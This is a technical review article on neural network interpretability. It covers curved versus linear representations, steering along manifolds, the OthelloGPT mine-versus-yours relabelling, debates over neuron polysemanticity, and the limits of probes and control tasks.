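*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A network with a circle of months could instead find the answer by turning halfway round the circle.

The researchers located the calculation with distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace of the embedding so that copying only that part from one question into another changes the answer as if a chosen variable had been swapped. At the end of the prompt, swapping the starting month this way worked over 95% of the time until layer 18. After that layer's MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points and swapping the answer began to work, so the layer combines the two inputs. Yet probes could not reliably find a circle of answers at that position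 until layers 22 to 25.

The most direct evidence comes from copying part of an embedding from one task into another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it output 14. It never output a month, although it sometimes gave 114, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both mean March. The model often got the sum right even when it got the month wrong. For example, it failed on "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. For failed questions like this one, copying into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

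The curves used in this addition are the circles of the number helix. Probes trained on ordinary sums found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and setting the corresponding angles to a new sum steered the answers about months, days and hours. The researchers had to make the new values ten times as large as the natural ones, so later layers may also use something besides these circles. Switching off 28 neurons they identified, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

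The neurons also make the rotation more plausible. To find the cosine of a sum of angles, one needs products:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Each neuron in Llama's MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the number being added. The outputs of neurons with the same period then add up to a vector that points towards the correct angle.

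These findings are consistent with those of Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle at the word for the day and changed which day entered the calculation. Feucht and colleagues studied the calculation that follows. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least, the circle helps to specify the input, but the network doesn't find the answer by moving around it.

### Seven points or a continuous ring?

A curve through the embeddings of the seven days includes positions that no day occupies, which may represent times such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted Monday's embedding towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

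Gupta and colleagues reproduced shifts of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were small. Clock times moved a day's embedding by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather moved it by similar amounts. Of the variation due to the hour, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the circle. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers then pushed the day's embedding halfway towards its neighbour, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of equal length outside the plane, along the direction in which late and early times differ, changed it by one to two hours.

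Embeddings of sentences that are uncertain between two days don't lie in the gaps between days either. For sentences about a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, each embedding stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. As the sentence became more evenly balanced, the embedding moved inwards along that line, and at an even split it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre. Averaging many such embeddings would produce a point between the two days, where hardly any individual embeddings lie.

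Gupta and colleagues also moved embeddings around the circle at layer 2 in equal steps and observed the effect at layer 28 and in the output. The steps had little effect near a day and a large effect between days. The researchers take low sensitivity as a sign that the network normally produces embeddings of that kind, but say this interpretation needs more work. Part of the pattern comes from the output logits for the day names, but some of it remained when they removed those logits. On balance, the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in calendar order. It may be of little help in understanding attributes that vary continuously, such as colour, because there are only seven day names.

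### Encoding by size, and counting characters

Encodings can depart from fixed directions in ways other than curves. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. These networks read one symbol at a time and keep a single embedding, so by the end of the input that embedding has to hold the entire sequence.

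In their networks with 512 and 1,024 coordinates, each position had its own linear subspace. Swapping one position's subspace between two sequences produced the predicted output 91% and 100% of the time, respectively. The same edit never worked in networks with 48 and 64 coordinates, although these networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences perfectly. Swapping subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked no better. The search method was probably not at fault, because it found linear subspaces in equally small networks that did not feed their outputs back in as inputs.

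The small networks store symbols at different scales, much as the number 0.347 holds the digits 3, 4 and 7 in a single coordinate. A few cut-offs are enough to identify the first digit, but identifying the second requires subtracting 0.3 first. Adding 0.05 changes the second digit from 4 to 9, because 0.05 is the difference between the two digits scaled to that position. Csordás and colleagues edited the embeddings similarly, by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled according to position. This worked 83% of the time with 48 coordinates and 87% with 64.

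The networks produce these scales with a gate z, a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. At every step, the new embedding is (1 − z) times the old one plus z times the new input. In a small network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each later symbol enters at a smaller scale. In a large network, the gates close sharply at different times, so different coordinates store different positions.

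This counts against the strong linear representation hypothesis, because position changes the output as predicted and no separate directions for the positions could be found. The networks are tiny, however, and the larger ones used linear subspaces instead. The scaled edits still worked about 95% of the time in the two largest networks, where linear edits also succeeded. A successful edit therefore shows that one description of the encoding is adequate, but another description may be adequate too.

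The best example from a language model in public use is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how it breaks lines in text of fixed width, which requires it to count characters although it receives text as tokens. The model adds up token lengths, and its embeddings represent the running count along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" these curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The estimates end up along perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't. For instance, if one direction held the space left on the line and another the length of the next word, the model would have to start a new line whenever the second exceeded the first. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions. They also found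 character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

### Steering along a curve

Steering adds a vector to an embedding to change the network's behaviour, usually by moving the embedding along a straight line. But if an attribute lies on a curve, a straight line between two of its values passes through a region where the network's own embeddings seldom lie.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved paths in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers averaged the embeddings for each correct answer to addition questions about days, months, letters and ages, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. The days and months formed loops, and the letters and ages open curves. The researchers then moved from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along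 the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, the most likely answer tended to jump between answers that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's unedited output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs were from it. They also checked whether distances between embeddings matched distances along the output curve.

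| Task | Straying, straight path | Straying, curved path | Correlation with output distance, straight | Correlation with output distance, along curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

A reverse test gave a similar but weaker result. The researchers searched for embeddings that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. These embeddings lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight path did. The agreement was good for days, months and letters (R² of 0.75 to 0.78) but lower for ages (0.47).

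The curve helps only when someone wants intermediate values or stops steering partway, because both paths begin and end at the same average embeddings. It offers no advantage for simply replacing Monday with Thursday. The choice of layer also matters. Layer 28 is close to the output of this 32-layer model, and when Gupta and colleagues steered on the same prompts at layer 2, the changes happened in steps instead of smoothly. The smoothness that Wurgaft and colleagues observed may therefore occur mainly in the last few layers.

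They obtained similar results with a curved surface that the model learns within a single prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and showed the model a long random walk across it. Moving an embedding along one coordinate of the fitted surface shifted the predicted position vertically but not horizontally. Steering along a straight line again made the predicted position jump between the endpoints.

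In a small video model of a car on a hill, the curved path produced frames of a car moving smoothly uphill, while the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars. For this model, the frames are better evidence than the probabilities, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated its "output" probabilities from distances between the embedding and the averages they had drawn the curve through. Some agreement between the probabilities and the curve was therefore guaranteed.

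### When straight steering becomes unreliable

In practice, most steering targets behaviours, such as flattery or refusal, for which nobody has found a curve. The usual method is to collect pairs of prompts with and without the behaviour and average the differences between their embeddings. Adding this average often works overall, but on some inputs it does nothing or has the opposite effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined when this happens, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat.

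Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. If the differences for two prompt pairs are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. If the differences are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the average is (0.2, 0) and the similarity is only 0.20, so the steering vector represents neither pair well. Steering was also more reliable when the steering direction better separated embeddings with the behaviour from those without it. Changing the wording of the training prompts mattered less. Seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

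The thesis concludes that a single direction is too simple to approximate behaviours that the model encodes non-linearly. The four-point example from the first section is an extreme case. Turning the man at (1, −1) into the woman at (1, 1) requires adding (0, 2), while turning the man at (−1, 1) into the woman at (−1, −1) requires adding (0, −2). The two differences cancel, so there is no steering vector. But disagreement among the differences could also mean that the model barely represents the behaviour, or that the prompts in each pair differ in other ways. The two predictors indicate when a straight edit is likely to fail, but not whether a curved one would do better.

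### Which attributes the cases cover

Almost all the confirmed cases involve values with an order or a cycle: days, months, numbers, letters, ages, character counts and positions. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. These values usually have natural distances between them, and researchers knew the right arrangement before they fitted the curve. That makes an intervention easy to score, since moving three places round the week should change the answer by three days.

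No confirmed curved encoding represents gender, honesty or a safety-related behaviour such as deception or refusal. Lee and colleagues' survey lists studies that found linear encodings for all of these. A direction can predict an attribute well and still miss some of it, so these attributes may also have a non-linear part, and researchers may not have looked as hard for curves. Engels and colleagues' search was open to any attribute, and the features they could interpret were cycles and dates. They could not tell whether few others exist, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

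## How much of the apparent non-linearity comes from the choice of label or basis?

Researchers studying how networks encode days, months and numbers knew which label to use before they fitted a curve. When the right label is less obvious, an encoding can look non-linear under one label and linear under another. The standard example is a small network trained on the board game Othello.

### Black and white, mine and yours

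In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called OthelloGPT on sequences of legal moves, only to predict a legal next move. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can move, since the other four hold discs from the start. The training data included no description of the rules or the board.

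The researchers then trained probes to predict from an embedding whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did this accurately and linear probes did it badly, so OthelloGPT appeared to encode the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the label to whether each disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). The table shows each probe's accuracy in per cent at four of the eight points (numbered 0 to 7) where they read the network.

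| Probe and label | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 4 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at each move gives 61.8% accuracy. The linear colour probe scores 75%, but it probably detects little about colour. Slightly under half the squares are empty on average over a 60-move game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 73%.

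A linear probe fails on colour for the same reason it failed in the four-point example, which is that the label is a product of two features. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on odd-numbered moves and −1 on even-numbered ones. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves, so the colour is the product mt, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the embedding has a direction for m. Black discs are at the "mine" end half the time and at the "yours" end the other half, and so are white discs. Averaged over a game, the two colours have the same position along that direction, so a linear probe can't tell them apart. A non-linear probe can distinguish them by combining m with t.

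If OthelloGPT had instead used one direction for colour and another for whose turn it is, "mine or yours" would have looked non-linear. Neither label is simpler in itself, but ownership suits the task better because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for a legal move are the same for both players. That paper reports almost the same accuracies for the ownership label, and its linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer OthelloGPT.

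To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partly played games and chose a disc to flip in each. They added the "mine" or "yours" vector to the embedding at each layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' older method, which uses the non-linear probe to adjust the embedding in several steps, left 0.12. When the edit removed a disc instead, adding the "empty" vector left 0.02 errors and the older method left 0.11.

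Both edits work, so the intervention doesn't prove that ownership is the only correct description. At any given move, changing a disc from white to black also changes its owner. The attention heads provide better evidence. Some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, switching between odd and even positions as the turn changes. This pattern fits ownership and does not depend on a probe.

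The board representation also doesn't fully explain the network's play. From about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions correctly in these late positions, so the network may use both the board and simpler rules.

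### When a new label helps

Nanda and colleagues give another example from Newton's law of gravity, in which force depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a network that computes this force has a neuron equal to the squared distance, we can accurately describe the neuron as either a non-linear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance. The second description is closer to what the calculation requires.

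Some linear label always exists, because any weighted sum of the coordinates defines one. Finding one is therefore informative only if the label means something and the network uses it, both of which are true in Othello.

A label that works better for a researcher may still be the wrong one for an auditor. In Othello, colour is easy to recover from ownership because everyone knows the move number. Suppose instead that a network encoded whether the person described in a text has the same gender as its author, and encoded the author's gender separately. A linear probe for the person's gender could fail even though the embedding contained both pieces of information needed to work it out. An auditor who had to remove the person's gender from the embedding could not just remove an attribute that was easier to find.

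The confirmed curved encodings can also be described linearly, in a limited sense. When days are encoded on a circle, a linear probe can recover the cosine and sine of a day's angle, but not the day's number. This replaces one attribute with two, and the days still lie on a loop. By contrast, the Othello relabelling replaces a label that requires a product with one that a single linear probe per square can recover.

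### Linear for which network, layer, attribute and inputs?

Lee and colleagues take Othello as evidence that "linear" is incomplete as a description of an attribute. The first section gave their definition in words. As a formula, it requires weights W and constants b such that

E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the embedding of input x at the chosen layer, y(x) is the correct label, ℓ is a loss that scores errors, ε is the tolerance, and E is the average over the chosen distribution of inputs. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the left-hand side is the probe's error rate, or one minus its accuracy.

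Applied to OthelloGPT with a tolerance of 5%, the definition gives different verdicts for the same network:

| Reading point | Attribute | Inputs | Error of linear probe | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mine, yours, empty | All moves | 1.0% | Yes |
| 4 | Black, white, empty | All moves | 25.0% | No |
| 4 | Black, white, empty | Odd moves only | About 2% at most | Yes |
| 0 | Mine, yours, empty | All moves | 9.1% | No |

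The third row follows from the first. "Black" and "mine" are the same label on odd moves, which make up half of all moves, so a probe with 1% error on all moves can have at most about 2% error on the odd ones. Each "no" assumes that training found nearly the best possible linear probe. Raising the tolerance to 30% would make all four answers "yes", so a researcher has to state the tolerance too.

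The choice of inputs also matters for older models. Word embeddings became famous for analogies such as subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman", which gives a vector close to "queen". Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, had 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this type but less than 30% on a larger benchmark with more kinds of relation.

The second part of the definition is about use. A specified intervention on the embedding must change the output as a change in the attribute would. Nanda and colleagues have evidence that ownership in Othello meets both parts of the definition.

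Without such details, the weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, is almost impossible to refute. Finding a curved feature doesn't contradict it, because the hypothesis only covers some features. Refuting it would require showing that no feature of any network is represented as a direction, and new networks keep appearing. It is also too easy to confirm, since one good linear probe is enough. Lee and colleagues add that confirming it for one feature doesn't confirm it for another, even if both have the same name. For example, one study of "gender" tests whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another looks at gender bias in sentences about nurses.

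The strong hypothesis is easier to refute, since a single feature without a direction would be enough to refute it, but people first have to agree on what counts as a feature of the network. The colour of Othello discs looked like a counterexample in 2022, but a year later it seemed to be the wrong label for a feature that did have directions.

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022. Many cite the hypothesis to justify linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders without testing it for the attribute and layer they study. Their results may well be correct, but a linear result for sentiment in one model is weak support for using a linear method on deception in another. The definition makes individual claims testable, but it doesn't specify which label to try or explain why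 some attributes pass the test and others fail.

### Changes of coordinates

A label determines what a probe has to predict, whereas a basis determines which coordinates describe the embedding. Changing the basis has less effect on linear probing than one might expect. Suppose we replace every embedding h with h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed vector. This is called an affine change. A linear probe with weights w and constant b still works if we replace them with

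w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and b′ = b − w′·t,

because w′·h′ + b′ then equals w·h + b for every input. An affine change therefore can't make a linear encoding non-linear, or the reverse. That takes a non-linear change, such as adding the product x₁x₂ as a coordinate. In practice, training often penalises large weights, and the penalty does depend on the coordinates, so a trained probe's accuracy may vary somewhat.

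Many other claims are more sensitive. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should state which changes of coordinates leave a representation the same. They describe these changes with groups, which in mathematics are sets of transformations that can be combined and undone. Three groups are common, each contained in the one before:

| Group | Allowed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
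| Affine | Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Straight lines, dimensions of subspaces, linear readability |
| Similarity | Rotation, reflection, equal scaling in all directions, plus a shift | Also angles between differences of embeddings |
| Isometry | Rotation, reflection, plus a shift | Also lengths and distances |

An affine change of coordinates can stretch a circle of days into a long ellipse and bunch some of the days together, but the days still form a closed loop in a plane, in the same order. The loop is therefore a property of the representation that doesn't depend on which affine coordinates we choose, although the even spacing of the days does.

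A similar problem arises when researchers compare the direction a probe reads with the direction used for steering. If both are (1, 1), doubling the first coordinate of every embedding changes the steering vector to (2, 1), because it is a difference between embeddings. The probe's weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between the two falls from 1 to 0.8, although steering still changes the probe's reading by 2. Yao and colleagues conclude that the two vectors are different kinds of object and that the angle between them has no meaning until someone chooses a way to measure lengths and angles.

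They find that an influential study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues mixes assumptions. Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector for refusal and used it in two ways. They added it to embeddings, where its length mattered, and they removed the component of embeddings along it, which depended only on its direction. Both edits changed the model's behaviour, and both are legitimate, but the conclusion that refusal has a single direction combines results that depend on different properties of the vector.

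Sometimes a network's design determines which changes to its vectors are harmless. An attention head computes a "query" vector q and a "key" vector k, and uses only their dot product to set how strongly one word attends to another. With q = (1, 1) and k = (3, 1), the dot product is 4. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve that of every key, the vectors become (2, 1) and (1.5, 1), and the dot product is still 4. Suitable changes to the weights would do this without affecting any output. The angle between two queries can therefore change while the network computes exactly the same function, so it depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network has.

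### Are single neurons easier to read than they looked?

The choice of basis matters most to researchers who want to interpret coordinates one at a time. They usually choose the *neurons*, the hidden units inside an MLP layer. The MLP's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values before applying the function and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would change the output. This distinguishes the neurons from an arbitrary set of directions.

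Neurons nevertheless seemed a poor basis because many respond to apparently unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity and usually attribute it to superposition. Nick Cammarata helped establish that view but now disputes it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026, he argues that most of these neurons have one main function and that researchers had described them badly.

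His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a description devised to fit cats and cars has little support until it also predicts how the neuron responds to other images.

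As quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more related things during training. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another model, a neuron for "pr" also responded to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain words with "pr". Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine unrelated concepts because they rarely occur together.

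The essay's figures come from two language models. In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, an automated project there interpreted only 1.7% (about 5,200) of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a larger, newer open model, thezvi quotes a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related branches. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. "Poles" presumably means that he counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He says that models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

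thezvi objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The models, the tools and the units being counted all differ. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL come from different tools and apparently different standards. The first seems to measure whether an automated method could explain a neuron, and the second whether a person working with AI judges it to have one main meaning. Chance in a sample of 500 would account for an error of only about four percentage points either way, and the larger uncertainty is over what counts as "one main meaning".

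Neel Nanda, who first noticed the ownership encoding in OthelloGPT and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The history of the "do it yourself" neuron may explain why it responds to both the letters and the phrase, but someone who sees it fire still doesn't know which is present.

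Nanda also worries about completeness, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous in combination with a neuron for socks, and describing the two separately would not reveal that. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and outsiders can't check how he judged the neurons in Qwen3-32B until the companion paper with the technical details is published. The cat-and-car example is persuasive because others can test its predictions, but it concerns one neuron in an image model.

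### From neurons to the embeddings between layers

If Cammarata is right about neurons, part of the conclusion also applies to embeddings. Each neuron in GPT-2 XL is in effect a linear probe, learned during training, on the rescaled embedding entering its layer. A neuron that reliably separated texts with an attribute from texts without it would show that the embedding encodes the attribute linearly at that point, and that the network computes that reading. Having "one main job" is a weaker property, because a neuron that fires only for V shapes may still miss many of them.

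The argument is weaker for Qwen3-32B. Its neurons multiply two weighted sums, like the Llama neurons that helped to add months, so a single neuron can compute the product in the four-point example. A clean neuron in Qwen3-32B could therefore detect an attribute that no linear probe can read from the embedding.

Clean neurons also don't rule out superposition in the embeddings. The forum post *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* separates the claim that a neuron does more than one thing from the claim that a feature involves more than one neuron. Cammarata's percentages concern the first claim. He accepts that an attribute such as deception may consist of many smaller parts, in which case no single neuron would represent it, even if every neuron represented only one thing.

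The sizes of the layers also suggest superposition. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and each neuron adds its own vector to an embedding with only 1,600 coordinates. At most 1,600 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some of the neurons' vectors have to overlap. If most of those neurons have distinct meanings, the embedding has to hold them in superposition.

Later layers take weighted sums of the embeddings passed between layers, so in many models one could rotate all these embeddings and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. Their individual coordinates, unlike MLP neurons, are then no more natural as units than any other directions. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need separate tools for MLPs and for these embeddings, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He regards MLPs as fairly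 tractable already, but for the embeddings he favours a method that looks for subspaces of several dimensions. In vision models, such a method finds a subspace of a few dimensions for "rabbit", with the ears in one part and the face in another.

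## Does a stronger probe find what the network stores, or work it out for itself?

Even with a suitable label, a researcher can choose a probe that is too weak or too strong. A linear probe misses the attribute in the four-point example, although the embedding fully determines it. A strong probe can compute an attribute that the network never computed. Suppose that OthelloGPT's embeddings held only a list of the moves so far. Those moves determine the board, so a large enough probe, trained on enough games, could learn the rules and replay each game to find the colour of every disc. The probe would also be accurate on new games, so testing it on them would not show whether the network had worked out the board.

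There is no sharp line between the two cases. Even the MLP that solves the four-point example, which needs only two hidden units, does some computing. Most proposed remedies are therefore meant to measure how much of the computation the probe does.

### Why mutual information can't settle it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that finding an attribute and working it out are the same thing, at least if probing is meant to measure information. Let X be the input, H its embedding and Z an attribute of the input. Suppose that no two inputs ever produce exactly the same embedding. Then some function, however complicated, recovers X from H. Computation can't increase mutual information, so

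I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; H) ≥ I(Z; X recovered from H) = I(Z; X).

The first and last terms are equal, so all of them are. The embedding contains exactly as much information about every attribute as the input does. This holds at any layer, whether the network is trained or has random weights.

The assumption is reasonable for language models because their embeddings are vectors of real numbers, so two different sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same embedding if we ignore rounding. It fails for networks designed to discard part of the input. For example, a classifier that averages word embeddings gives the same vector to two biographies that contain the same words in a different order.

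A probe gives a lower bound on the information. If U(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the embedding, in bits, and the probe's average logarithmic loss on fresh data is L bits, then

I(Z; H) ≥ U(Z) − L.

A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound on how much information an embedding holds about an attribute, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, whatever its size. But they also acknowledge that this makes probing rather pointless. We already know that the embedding holds as much information about the attribute as the sentence does, so we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

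Their own probes fell well short of this ideal. They probed a multilingual version of BERT, a language model from Google, for parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best. For comparison they used fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory BERT's embeddings can't contain less information than fastText's, because they also identify the word. Yet BERT did better in only five languages. In English it left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech and fastText left 0.39, but in Turkish BERT left 0.36 and fastText 0.23. These results don't contradict the theorem, because probes trained on limited data don't reach the bound. Their scores therefore partly reflect how easy an attribute is to learn from the embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should define this "ease of extraction"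 and measure it directly.

### What a stronger probe costs

A linear probe on an embedding with 1,000 coordinates has 1,000 weights and a constant. A probe that can also use the product of any two different coordinates, as the four-point example requires, needs 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 more weights.

Even the linear probe has enough freedom to overfit. To fit n labelled embeddings, it's enough to solve the n equations

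w·hᵢ + b = +1 or −1,

with the sign given by each label. With d coordinates there are d + 1 unknowns. If n = d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have exactly one solution for any choice of signs. A linear probe can therefore fit 1,001 biographies perfectly even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

Cover's theorem, from 1965, covers larger samples as well. For n points in general position in d dimensions, it gives the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce as

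2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. For the four combinations of two yes-or-no attributes, which are four points in a plane, this is 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as before. When n = 2(d + 1), the formula gives exactly half of all labellings. So with 1,000 coordinates and 2,002 biographies, a random labelling still has an even chance of being perfectly separable.

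The probe with products is a linear probe in 500,500 coordinates, so by the same reasoning it can fit arbitrary labels on 500,501 points, which is more than the number of biographies in *Bias in Bios*. These numbers are only a guide, because real embeddings often cluster on lower-dimensional shapes, where general position fails, and penalties on large weights also restrict a probe.

A probe that has fitted random labels will do no better than chance on new embeddings. Overfitting therefore tends to make a strong probe look worse than it should, as long as the researcher tests it on separate data. With 2,000 labels, a product probe could easily miss a product that is there, so an MLP's failure on a small dataset is weak evidence that an attribute is absent.

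### Control tasks

Testing a probe on separate data is less helpful when the probe can memorise things that appear in both the training and test data, such as words. A probe that recognises "the" can label its part of speech correctly every time, whether or not the network has computed parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, a recurrent language model. For each distinct word, they drew a part of speech at random and used it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Since these labels have no basis in language, a probe has to learn them word by word. The probe's *selectivity* is

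accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

They also tested a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. For the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words with a weighted sum of products of their embedding coordinates.

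| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

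For parts of speech, the large MLP gains only 0.1 points over the linear probe and is far better at memorising, so its gain isn't evidence of a non-linear encoding. The result for dependencies is less clear, because after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%, against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They conclude that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's syntactic information.

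The large MLP's mistakes suggest how a probe can work out a label for itself. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the MLP picked up signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so preferring the linear probe increases the risk of misreading the embedding. They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

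Selectivity is also misleading when the attribute is non-linear. An MLP can fit all 16 labellings of the four points, so it would score 100% on any random labelling of them and have a selectivity of zero, even though it is the only probe that can decode the attribute.

The result also depends on which control the researcher chooses, because *selectivity* is a good check against one named shortcut but gives little evidence about others. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the embedding itself encodes the attribute, yet the probe that replays Othello games could look selective or unselective depending on the control. If every game had its own random labels, no probe could predict them for new games, and this one would look highly selective. If the random label depended only on the latest move, the probe would learn it easily and look unselective.

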